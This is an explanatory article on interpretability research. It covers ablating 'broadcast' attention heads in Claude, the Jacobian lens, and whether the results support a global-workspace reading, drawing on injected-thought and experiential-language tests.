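# Ablating broadcast heads in transformers: selective effects on behaviour and the case for a global workspace

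## Attention heads, ablation and the global workspace

Broadcast heads are attention heads in a language model that copy nameable concepts from one place in a text to later places. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes them in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The researchers ranked the attention heads in Claude's middle layers by how strongly and faithfully their weights copy such concepts, then set the output of the top 1% to zero. On ordinary text, this changed the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at 5% of positions. In a second test, the researchers added a concept's vector to the model's activations during the user's message and asked the model what thought it detected. Zeroing the broadcast heads reduced the rate at which it named the right concept from 0.54 to 0.09.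 Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed 2% of next-token predictions and left the reports intact.

Gurnee and colleagues take this, along with a larger set of experiments, as evidence that Claude has something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a shared store of limited capacity whose contents become available to many mental processes at once. Whether the ablation supports that reading depends on how a transformer moves information, what one can infer from switching a part off, and what global workspace theory claims about brains.

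### The residual stream and what a head does to it

Claude is a transformer, a type of neural network that cuts text into tokens and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update for position t at layer ℓ, which in plain notation is

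r(t, ℓ+1) = r(t, ℓ) + Attn(t, ℓ) + MLP(t, ℓ)

Attn is the sum of the layer's attention head outputs. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the output of a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding, W_U, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. The stream is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can use different directions for different messages. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

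Since the MLP blocks never look beyond their own position, only attention can carry information from one token to another. A head does this in two steps that are mathematically separate. It first computes a set of attention weights A(i, j), which fix how much position i takes from each position j up to and including i. It then passes the vectors at those positions through a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at i:

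output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j), summed over all j ≤ i

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) gives the usual account of an attention head, in which the QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head reads and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it moves. Anyone can plot an attention pattern. The OV circuit is harder to interpret because the vector that passes through it is dense, and its individual coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name.

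The OV circuit depends only on the weights, so a researcher can multiply a vector that stands for "spider" by W_OV and see whether roughly the same vector comes out, without running the model on any text. Gurnee and colleagues select broadcast heads by a calculation of this sort. The calculation does not show whether the head ever attends to a position where "spider" is present, because the QK circuit determines attention. Elhage and colleagues note that each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so a single head can copy only a small part of the residual stream.

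Attention heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer sums their outputs, so removing one head removes one term from the sum. The other heads in that layer compute what they did before, but every later layer receives a changed input.

### Three ways to switch a head off

Researchers call such a removal an ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the ablation of attention heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues. They tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, on several tasks and found that most contributed very little.

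*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so "removing" a component means replacing its output with something else. Three replacements are common. A head's output on a given input can be thought of as its average over many inputs plus a deviation specific to that input.

- Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros. Both the average and the deviation disappear.
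- Mean ablation writes the average. Only the deviation disappears.
- Resample ablation writes the head's output on some other input. The average survives, and a deviation that belongs to a different text replaces the right one.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a set of inputs and preserve what is constant, so a researcher can isolate one task and leave, say, generic grammar processing alone. Zero ablation removes the constant part too, replacing the head's output with zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls "an arbitrary value to the model". If a head adds the same offset on every input, zeroing the head removes no information about the text, but it does remove an offset that later layers were trained with.

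Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, either because later layers process the input as if it were a different one or because they receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures what the component was for. To estimate it, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage and compared that damage with the damage from standard methods. They tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the minimum damage was 33.0% of that from mean ablation, 17.7% of that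 from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. On this task, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore due to using zero as the replacement value.

Gurnee and colleagues used zero ablation on the broadcast heads, so the figure is relevant here, although a small model on one artificial task is a weak guide to Claude. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of replacement matters less for the question they asked. *Through the Looking Glass* compared the three methods on two tests. The first removed the components thought to be important, to see whether the prediction needed them, and the score varied only between 74% and 81% across the methods. The second kept those components and replaced everything else, and the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. The broadcast-head experiment is like the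 first test because it removes a few heads and leaves the rest of the model in place.

### What selective damage can show

For more than a century, neuropsychologists have inferred what brain tissue does from the abilities patients lose and keep when it is damaged. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, H.M. could hold a short string of digits in mind for some seconds, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. This pattern, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, is called a single dissociation. It suggests that short-term and long-term memory rely on different mechanisms, but both might instead rely on the same mechanism, with lasting memories requiring more of its capacity.

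The patient K.F., who had an injury to the left hemisphere, showed the opposite pattern. He could repeat back only one or two spoken digits, yet his long-term learning was close to normal. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, which rules out the explanation that the tasks differ only in difficulty. Suppose that tasks A and B both draw on one resource, and that performance on each can only fall as the resource shrinks. If one lesion ruins A and spares B, and another ruins B and spares A, then the damage to A implies that the first lesion left less of the resource, while the damage to B implies that the second did, and these cannot both be true. A double dissociation does not prove that the brain contains two fully separate modules, because partly overlapping networks can produce the same pattern.

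Researchers can study many more lesions in language models than in patients, and the results can be erratic. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads in two versions of a DeepSeek reasoning model. In the smaller version, zeroing the heads they had linked to reasoning lowered the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6. Zeroing heads linked to trivia questions reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. In the larger version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. The competition has thirty problems, so the drop amounts to one problem and the rise to four. A fall in a score is hard to interpret without knowing how a lesion of the same size elsewhere in the network affects that score, and how the same lesion affects other tasks.

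The randomly chosen heads in the study of Claude serve the first of these purposes. They are a matched control, with the same number of heads taken from the same layers in each of five separate draws. The contrast between injected-thought reports and next-token prediction serves the second. The result is still a single dissociation, because ablating the control heads largely spares both behaviours and so doesn't produce the crossed pattern that a double dissociation requires.

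### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in the late 1980s, and the neuroscientist Dehaene later turned the proposal into a theory about neurons. In Baars's model, as Dehaene (2026) summarised it in a lecture at the Collège de France, perception and thought rely on many different specialised processors that work in parallel, for instance on recognising faces or on spatial orientation. At any moment a single coalition of these processors sends its output to the workspace, which has limited capacity and broadcasts what it holds to all the other processors. According to Baars, content becomes conscious through this process, and what the processors do on their own remains unconscious.

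Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed that the workspace physically consists of a distributed population of heavily interconnected neurons with long axons that reach across the brain. These neurons are active in effortful tasks that the specialised processors cannot handle alone, and they mobilise some processors and suppress others through descending connections. Later versions of the theory add that specialised modules compete for access to the workspace, and that the winner triggers what the theory's proponents call ignition. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020) describes ignition as a non-linear event, associated with recurrent processing (activity that loops back through the network), that amplifies and sustains a neural representation so that local processors can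 access it. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes conscious experience as unified and sequential because the workspace can hold only a few items at a time.

The theory also specifies which mental tasks need the workspace, and an ablation can test this. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) observed that a considerable amount of processing is possible without consciousness, but held that consciousness is required for some tasks, including keeping information in mind over time, combining operations in a novel way, and spontaneously generating intentional behaviour. Verbal report belongs with these, since investigators have long used a person's ability to describe a stimulus as the main sign that it was conscious. Applying a rule that someone announced a moment ago should need the workspace, while a practised routine, such as pressing a familiar button at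 a familiar signal, can proceed without it.

Damage to a workspace should therefore be selective, impairing report and flexible reasoning while sparing fluent routine performance. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this profile in Claude. Their claim concerns access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and they do not claim that it reproduces the brain's architecture. One of several objections to the analogy is that a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass.

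### The Jacobian lens

Looking for a workspace in a model requires a way to read what it might contain. Gurnee and colleagues start from verbal report. They look for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later.

Take the residual stream h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t, and nudge it slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that records how much each coordinate of the final vector moves for a small change in each coordinate of the earlier one. On a single prompt this matrix mixes two things, the model's general disposition to put a concept into words and the particular use of the concept in that context. Averaging is meant to isolate the general disposition:

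J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average runs over source positions t, over target positions t′ ≥ t, and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. It gives one matrix per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies that matrix to an activation and then performs the model's usual final steps, a normalisation and the unembedding:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ · h_ℓ ) )

The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the top few tokens give a readable description of the activation. Each row of the matrix W_U · J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the ranking geometrically, as ordering tokens by the inner product between their directions and the activation, largest first.

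An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. This works acceptably in late layers but badly in early ones, where the model encodes things differently. The J-lens corrects for the difference, but only on average and only to first order. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives conditions under which the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear readout of upcoming outputs, and characterises the error when the later layers are non-linear or the activations are not Gaussian. The J-lens also has only one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

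In the standard example, Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". To do so, it has to identify the animal. The word "spider" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens ranks it among its top tokens in the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, repeats the exercise on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In that model, "spiders" enters the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at the top. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

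A readout alone could reflect a by-product that has no effect on the rest of the computation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far Claude's activation extended along the "spider" vector and along the "ant" vector, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty prompts with a similar unstated middle step, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

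### The J-space and the workspace layers

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may together span the whole space, and almost any activation could be a mixture of them. Gurnee and colleagues add two restrictions to pick out a meaningful part. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. This set is a union of many narrow cones, one for each possible selection of vectors, so the word "space" is slightly misleading. Any activation can be split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. An algorithm called gradient pursuit finds the nearest point approximately.

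The limit of 25 comes from an experiment in which the researchers added J-lens vectors one by one to a reconstruction of the residual stream, stopping when another vector helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors levelled off at about 25. Those vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the residual stream carries lies outside the J-space. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space emerged during training and was not designed.

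Ablating the J-space itself is different from ablating broadcast heads. In J-space ablation, the researchers remove the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a band of layers. This erases content wherever it came from. Broadcast-head ablation stops certain heads from delivering content to later positions without directly erasing it, so whatever the model works out at a position can remain there.

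The J-lens yields coherent words only in part of the network. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace layers between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readouts look close to random below that band and mostly match the token the model is about to produce above it. Within the band, the same word tends to stay at the top of the readout across neighbouring positions, as one would expect of an abstract topic rather than a reaction to each token.

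All of these measures come from the J-lens, so the edges of the band could reflect where the lens works rather than where the model changes. To test this without the lens, the researchers replaced a country name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors, varied the proportions, and tracked where the resulting activation lay between the two pure cases. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, which supports the lower edge of the band. The switch stayed equally abrupt through the remaining layers, so the evidence for the upper edge still depends on the lens.

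## How broadcast heads are found in the weights

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues look for heads that specialise in carrying J-space content to later positions. They pass the J-lens vectors through W_OV, the matrix of each head's OV circuit. A head qualifies if its output is strong, as measured by gain, and still points to the word that went in, as measured by label preservation.

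### Gain

For a head H and a population P of directions, all of length 1, the gain is

gain(H, P) = mean of ‖W_OV · v‖ over v in P ÷ mean of ‖W_OV · r‖ over random directions r

The numerator is the average length of the vector the head writes when it receives a direction from the population. Heads with larger weights write longer vectors whatever they receive, so the denominator divides out this overall scale. A head that triples every vector has a gain of 1, as does a head that leaves every vector unchanged. A gain above 1 means the head responds more strongly to directions from the population than to random directions.

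High gains are possible because each head works in a small subspace. Suppose the residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, and a head copies the part of a vector that lies in a 128-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. A random vector would keep about √(128/8192), or one eighth, of its length. A vector wholly inside the subspace would keep all of its length, so the head's gain on a population of such vectors would be 8.

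Gain does not depend on the direction of the output. A head that turned every "spider" vector into a long "Tuesday" vector could have a very high gain but would be useless for relaying the concept of a spider.

### Label preservation

Label preservation measures whether a head outputs the same concept it receives. For each direction v_i in the population, the researchers compute the head's output, W_OV · v_i, and rank every direction in the population by its cosine similarity to that output. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If v_i is the closest direction to the output, its rank is 1. The score for v_i is the reciprocal of its rank, so a rank of 2 scores 0.5 and a rank of 10 scores 0.1. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over the population.

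In a population of two perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, a head that copies both scores 1, because each output has a cosine of 1 with the correct direction and 0 with the other. A head that swaps them scores 0.5, because the correct direction ranks second by cosine each time. Both heads write vectors of length 1, so they have the same gain despite their different scores.

A head that copied everything would also score 1 without specialising in concepts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compare each head's score with its score on random directions. The table shows this comparison for three heads in a four-dimensional residual stream, where v₁ and v₂ lie along the first two axes. All three heads preserve the length of every vector, so they have a gain of 1.

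| What the head does | Score on v₁ and v₂ | Score on random pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps v₁ with v₂, and the other two axes with each other | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Copies v₁ and v₂, reverses the other two axes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The 0.75 is chance level. With two candidates, a head that scrambles random directions ranks the right one first half the time, so its mean score is the average of 1 and 0.5. With 2,000 directions, chance level is about 0.004, so a selective head could have a difference close to 1.

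Because the score depends only on rank, the copy need not be exact. An output with a cosine of 0.2 to the right direction still gets the top score if no other direction is closer. But the sign matters, because a head that writes −v₁ when it receives v₁ suppresses the concept, and the right direction then ranks last.

Because the score on random directions is subtracted, a head does well only if it preserves the identity of concepts and also garbles other directions. Filtering those directions out is not enough. When the head that copies a 128-dimensional subspace and discards the rest is given a random vector, the part that survives has a cosine of about 0.125 with the original, whereas the closest of 2,000 other random vectors reaches only about 0.04. The head therefore scores nearly 1 on random directions too, and the difference is close to zero however well it copies concepts.

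### The selection rule

The researchers rank all heads in the workspace layers twice, once by gain and once by label preservation. A head's score is the worse of its two ranks, and the 1% of heads with the best scores are the broadcast heads. In a model with 50 workspace layers of 64 heads each, that would be 32 heads.

Gurnee and colleagues score each head by the worse of its ranks on gain and label preservation, which keeps out heads that rank well on only one. If the ranks were averaged, a head that came 1st on gain and 99th on label preservation would score 50 and place ahead of a head that came 55th and 60th, which would score 57.5. Using the worse rank, the two heads score 99 and 60, so the second places higher.

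The rule selects 1% of the heads for any population of vectors, even meaningless vectors in a model with no specialised heads. Showing that the heads selected for J-lens vectors are unusual therefore requires running the same selection on other populations and comparing the scores of the selected heads.

### Six populations of directions

Gurnee and colleagues ran the selection six times, each time for a different population. One was the J-lens vectors, and another was the same vectors after a random rotation. Three came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that writes each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The last was the output weights of MLP neurons, which are the directions in which the neurons write to the residual stream.

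The rotation multiplies every J-lens vector by one fixed random orthogonal matrix. This preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, and changes only how the set is oriented relative to the model's weights. The angles affect how hard the ranking is, because vectors for related words may lie close together and be hard for a head to distinguish. If J-lens vectors scored well only because of their spacing, or because they occupy few dimensions, the rotated set would score equally well.

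Rotated vectors are a fairly weak control, because training shapes the weights around directions the model uses, and a rotated vector is very unlikely to be one of them. The autoencoder features and neuron outputs are better comparisons in this respect because they come from the model's own activations and weights.

The three groups of autoencoder features differ in how closely they align with the J-space. To measure this, the researchers put a feature's direction through the J-lens and calculate how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens, which they call the lens-kurtosis, κ. The three groups were the top 1% of features by κ, the top 5%, and the middle half. A feature for numeric constraints and ranges has a κ of 20.9, and its top tokens include "limits", "Limit" and "lím". A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation has a κ of 0.5, and its top tokens are unrelated to page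 numbers.

The heads selected for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher than those selected for every other population, on both gain and label preservation. Among the autoencoder groups, the top 1% by κ had the highest-scoring heads. The heads selected for the middle half of features, the neuron outputs and the rotated vectors scored much lower. So the model contains heads that copy nameable concepts unusually strongly and faithfully, and this method finds no equally distinctive set for its other directions.

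Features that fire just before a particular word and push the model to write it also have a high κ, so a high κ does not always indicate abstract content. Gurnee and colleagues call these motor features and separate them from workspace features by checking whether the word follows. Ranking by κ alone does not separate the two, so the top groups can contain both.

### How much the J-lens builds in

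The J-lens averages how much a small change to an activation affects later outputs, so it favours directions with large effects. The comparison would be more informative if the J-lens vectors had been found without reference to how strongly the model transmits them.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what this average selects. They show that the strength with which the averaged Jacobian J transmits a direction v of length 1 is a product of three factors:

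‖J · v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the response to a nudge along v, across layers and later token positions. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) and the context coherence ρ_c(v) both lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence is high if the response stays steady from one later position to the next, and context coherence is high if the response is similar across texts. Each J-lens vector is a mixture of directions, weighted by how strongly J transmits them and how well their effects match the token.

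If heads copy a direction forward strongly, its magnitude rises and it tends to count for more in the J-lens vectors. Some of the high gain is therefore expected from how the lens works. The rotation doesn't correct for this, because it destroys the match between vectors and weights regardless of what produced that match. The autoencoder features don't fully avoid the problem either, because κ depends on the lens.

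The size of the effect in Claude is unclear. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on an idealised predictor and on two-layer transformers with four heads per layer, trained on sequences generated by three hidden variables. When they varied how long each variable persisted, the lens ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. They take no position on whether the favoured properties amount to a global workspace.

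As a robustness check, Gurnee and colleagues describe a variant of the lens that switches off attention between positions and counts only a nudge's effect on the current position. In this variant, heads cannot raise a direction's weight by transmitting it. If the variant's vectors identified much the same heads, the way the lens is built would explain less of the result.

Even then, the construction would not explain why a small set of heads stands out on both measures. Many heads that each transmit a concept weakly could produce the same average effect as a few heads that transmit it strongly, so this concentration is a property of Claude's weights.

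### Where the heads lie

The broadcast heads concentrate in the first half of the workspace layers (roughly 38% to 65% of the way through the network in Claude Sonnet 4.5). Gurnee and colleagues connect this to the number of dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy. In the early layers, the vectors occupy only a small part of the residual stream. The number of dimensions rises sharply where the workspace begins and again, less sharply, near the output. Within the workspace layers, the vectors occupy the fewest dimensions in the first half, so a single head, with its small subspace, can carry a larger share of them there.

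This explanation also limits what we can infer from the heads' location. Later layers might relay just as much J-space content by dividing it among many heads that each handle a few concepts. The selection would miss those heads because none of them would score well on an average over the whole population.

The selected heads are also not reserved for the J-space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space shares all its units with other content.

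### Measurements that do not single out heads

In an appendix to the study of Claude, Gurnee and colleagues compute how strongly each head in the next layer picks up a given direction through its value weights, which form the reading half of the OV circuit. The composition score is the variance of these strengths across heads, scaled so that a random direction has an expected score of 1. For example, four heads with strengths of 0.5 each have zero variance, while strengths of 1.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average but a variance of 0.48. A high score means that some heads pick up the direction much more strongly than others.

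The researchers repeated the calculation for the query and key weights and for the output weights of heads in the previous layer. J-lens vectors and high-κ features scored far above other directions on the value and output weights, and above the baseline by a smaller margin on the query and key weights. J-space content therefore plays a larger part in what attention moves than in determining where attention goes.

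Results from a variant of the J-lens that holds the attention pattern fixed are consistent with this. The variant excludes any effect a nudge has on where heads attend and measures only its effect on what they move. It recovered unstated concepts about as well as the standard lens, and ablating its directions could have a larger effect on the model's output.

The composition score has the advantage of covering all heads in a layer, with no cut-off at 1%. But it doesn't test whether a head preserves labels, so a head that turned every concept into a different one would raise the score as much as one that copied each concept unchanged.

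The same analysis offers some support for the lower edge of the workspace, and this support doesn't depend on the lens because the calculation uses only the model's weights. The output directions of MLP neurons scored moderately above the baseline on attention weights at the start of the workspace layers, and their scores fell back shortly afterwards.

### Amplification by the MLP layers

Heads carry content across positions, but content also has to reach later layers at the same position, and Gurnee and colleagues found a related result in the MLP blocks. They fed each J-lens vector into the next layer's MLP block and divided the length of the output by the median output length for random directions. The ratio was about 1 before the workspace layers, rose to roughly 10 within them, and fell again near the end of the network. For the output directions of single neurons, it stayed near 1 throughout.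 J-lens vectors also connect to many neurons in the workspace layers. When the researchers matched each neuron to the most similar direction in an equal mix of J-lens vectors and neuron directions, the share that matched a J-lens vector rose from about 15% before the workspace layers to 60–65% within them. The tenfold figure is approximate, because an MLP block is non-linear and may treat a vector differently when it is combined with the rest of an activation.

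### What the weights leave open

An OV circuit is linear, so the tests on single vectors carry over better to real activations. Apart from normalisation, the head's output for a mixture is the sum of its outputs for the parts. But most of the mixture lies outside the J-space, which holds at most about a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations. If a head had a gain of 1 on both the J-space part and the rest, and the two did not overlap, J-space content would make up a tenth of the variance in its output. If the gain on J-space content were 3 and the gain on the rest were still 1, the share would be half. A broadcast head may therefore carry a good deal besides nameable concepts, and ablating it removes that too.

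The selection also leaves out when and where a head attends, so a head that copies concepts perfectly may still relay very little. Two heads with the same OV circuit could serve different purposes if one attended to the previous word and the other to the subject of the conversation.

The weights also do not show whether the model uses what a head copies. Later layers might not use the copy, or other heads might deliver the same content. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran the model with the broadcast heads switched off, which changed both its J-lens readouts and some of its behaviour.

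## The case that the ablation exposes a workspace

If the broadcast heads carry J-space content to later positions, removing them should disrupt Claude's use of that content there and leave most other behaviour intact. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this prediction by ablating the heads.

### The ablation and its four results

Gurnee and colleagues set the output of every broadcast head to zero at every token position, in both the user's message and Claude's answer, so the broadcast heads can't carry information over any distance. They did the same to each of the five random sets of heads in the matched control. Matching the layers matters because the broadcast heads sit mostly in the first half of the workspace, where damage passes through more of the network before it reaches the output. The researchers use Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless they state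 otherwise, and they name no other model for this experiment.

The researchers measured how much the J-lens readouts changed, how often the model's top prediction changed, how often the model named a concept injected into its activations, and how often its writing used the language of experience.

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the worst-hit layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
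| Positions where the top next-token prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of naming an injected concept (0.54 in the intact model) | 0.09 | No lower than intact |
| Experiential language score | Falls by about a third of the drop from J-space ablation | Essentially unchanged |

### J-lens readouts and ordinary prediction

To measure how the ablation changed the J-lens readouts, the researchers ran the intact and ablated models on documents that resemble pretraining text. At each position and layer, they counted how many of the intact model's top 25 J-lens tokens were still in the top 25 after the ablation. At the layers in the middle of the workspace where the ablation did the most harm, about 17 of the 25 remained when the broadcast heads were switched off, compared with 21 or 22 when random heads were switched off as a control.

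This count may overstate how much content changed, because related words often appear together in a J-lens readout and one can replace another without any change of topic. Splitting the activation into a few J-lens vectors, as the researchers do elsewhere, gives a less repetitive list, so counting from that list would come closer to counting concepts. The tokens that remain are also hard to interpret, since other heads may have delivered them or the model may have computed them anew at that position.

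Ablating the broadcast heads changed about a third of Claude's J-lens readout in the worst-hit layers but changed its top prediction at only 5% of positions, and a changed prediction is not always a worse one. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from this contrast that these heads change what the J-space holds and affect the output only indirectly. However, the two measures differ in sensitivity, because a list of 25 tokens can change in many ways that leave its first entry in place. The two effects are also about the same size relative to the control. Ablating the broadcast heads displaced about 2.4 times as many J-lens tokens as ablating random heads did, and changed about 2.5 times as many predictions, though these ratios are calculated from rounded figures. Counting how many of the top 25 output tokens survive would give a fairer comparison.

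### The injected-thought test

In an injected-thought test, researchers add a concept to a model's activations but not to the text, then ask the model what it notices. *04 introspection*, a guide to running such experiments, gives one version of the prompt. The user explains that they study language models and can inject patterns into the model's internal representations, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is it about?"

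Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test from earlier work on introspection. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They also prefilled Claude's answer, which means they wrote its opening. The opening is a statement that Claude has detected a thought, and it ends with an opening quotation mark, so the model only has to supply the next word.

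With no injection, the most likely word was "elephant". The same word ranked near the top of the J-lens readout at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. This suggested that Claude fills the gap partly with whatever its J-space held while it was reading the question. To test this, the researchers added a single J-lens vector to the residual stream at every token of the user's message and sampled the answer again. When they added the vector for "lightning", Claude reported that the thought was about lightning. They repeated this for 100 concepts at a range of strengths, and Claude named the injected concept in most trials. In the lightning example, the injection did not make the word appear earlier in the answer, where nothing called for it. The vector therefore behaved like content that Claude could report when asked, rather than a constant push to say "lightning".

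The researchers also tested whether these reports depend on the J-space. They recorded Claude's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the difference into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part made up a median of 6–7% of the variance. When they scaled the parts to the same size and injected each one, the J-space part produced reports nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector did, while the remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength. When they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, so that the model could not rebuild the concept in the J-space, the remainder's effect fell almost to zero.

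A test without prefilled claims gave much the same result. Claude silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the chosen item for another along their J-lens vectors put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping only the J-space parts of the two concepts did so in 59% of trials, and swapping only the remainders did so in 5%.

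In the injected-thought test, the researchers add a concept's vector directly to the residual stream, so ablating the broadcast heads does not remove it. The concept is present throughout the user's message, but Claude has to name it at a later position, and only attention can carry information between positions. Ablating the broadcast heads cut the rate of correct reports by five sixths, even though 99% of the heads in the workspace layers and all the heads outside them were still working. Ablating random heads instead raised the rate slightly.

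This is the largest effect in the experiment and the most direct evidence of relaying. It is also a favourable case for the hypothesis, because the injected vectors come from the same population that the researchers used to select the heads. When Claude forms a concept itself, only a small part of it is in J-space, and the test does not show how much the broadcast heads matter in that case.

The prefilled answer already claims to have detected a thought, so Claude doesn't have to decide whether anything was injected, and the score measures only whether it identifies the concept. Performance on this kind of test can also depend on exactly what the prompt asks. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a model could sort injected vectors into four grades of strength with up to 70% accuracy, against 25% by chance, but that such self-reports were narrow and sensitive to the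 prompt. The fall from 0.54 to 0.09 is clear within one protocol, but neither figure is a good estimate of how well Claude reports its internal states in general.

### The experiential language score

Gurnee and colleagues measured how often Claude describes itself as if it had experiences. Their score depends only on the text, not on whether Claude experiences anything.

The main version of the test uses five prompts that ask Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness. Graders based on Claude Opus 4.6 make three yes-or-no judgements about each response, and the score is the average of the three. The graders may share habits with the model they are grading, but they apply the same rubrics to responses from the intact and ablated models, so a constant bias would largely cancel out when the two are compared.

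The researchers first showed that the score depends on the J-space. They ablated the J-space between 38% and 54% of the network's depth, roughly the first third of the workspace layers. Removing more than the usual ten directions or ablating later layers tended to make the responses incoherent. The score fell sharply in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while other perturbations of the same size in the same places left it near its usual level. The responses stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical. In Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, coherence broke down before the style changed.

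The readouts from the intact model suggest why. While Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens tokens at 58% of combinations of position and layer, compared with 23% for "thoughts", 17% for "feeling" and 7% for "conscious". These concepts appeared much less often among the model's next-token predictions at the same positions, so the readout did not just reflect the words of the answer.

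J-space ablation has a similar effect when Claude writes about someone else. When asked to imagine a person who has just opened a letter after years without contact, the ablated model still described the person in detail, but the description read more like a log of events. In a short-story test, the ablation reduced experiential language but lowered the quality grade only slightly. The score therefore seems to reflect a way of writing that draws on the J-space, whether the subject is Claude or another person.

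Switching off the broadcast heads reproduced roughly a third of the drop caused by J-space ablation. A partial effect makes sense if the heads only relay content, because a model without them can re-form a concept such as "thinking" from the words it has just written. Layer depth alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two ablations, because most of the broadcast heads lie in or near the layers where the researchers ablated the J-space. But a tenth or a half would have fitted the relay hypothesis equally well, so this result adds less support than the injected-thought test does.

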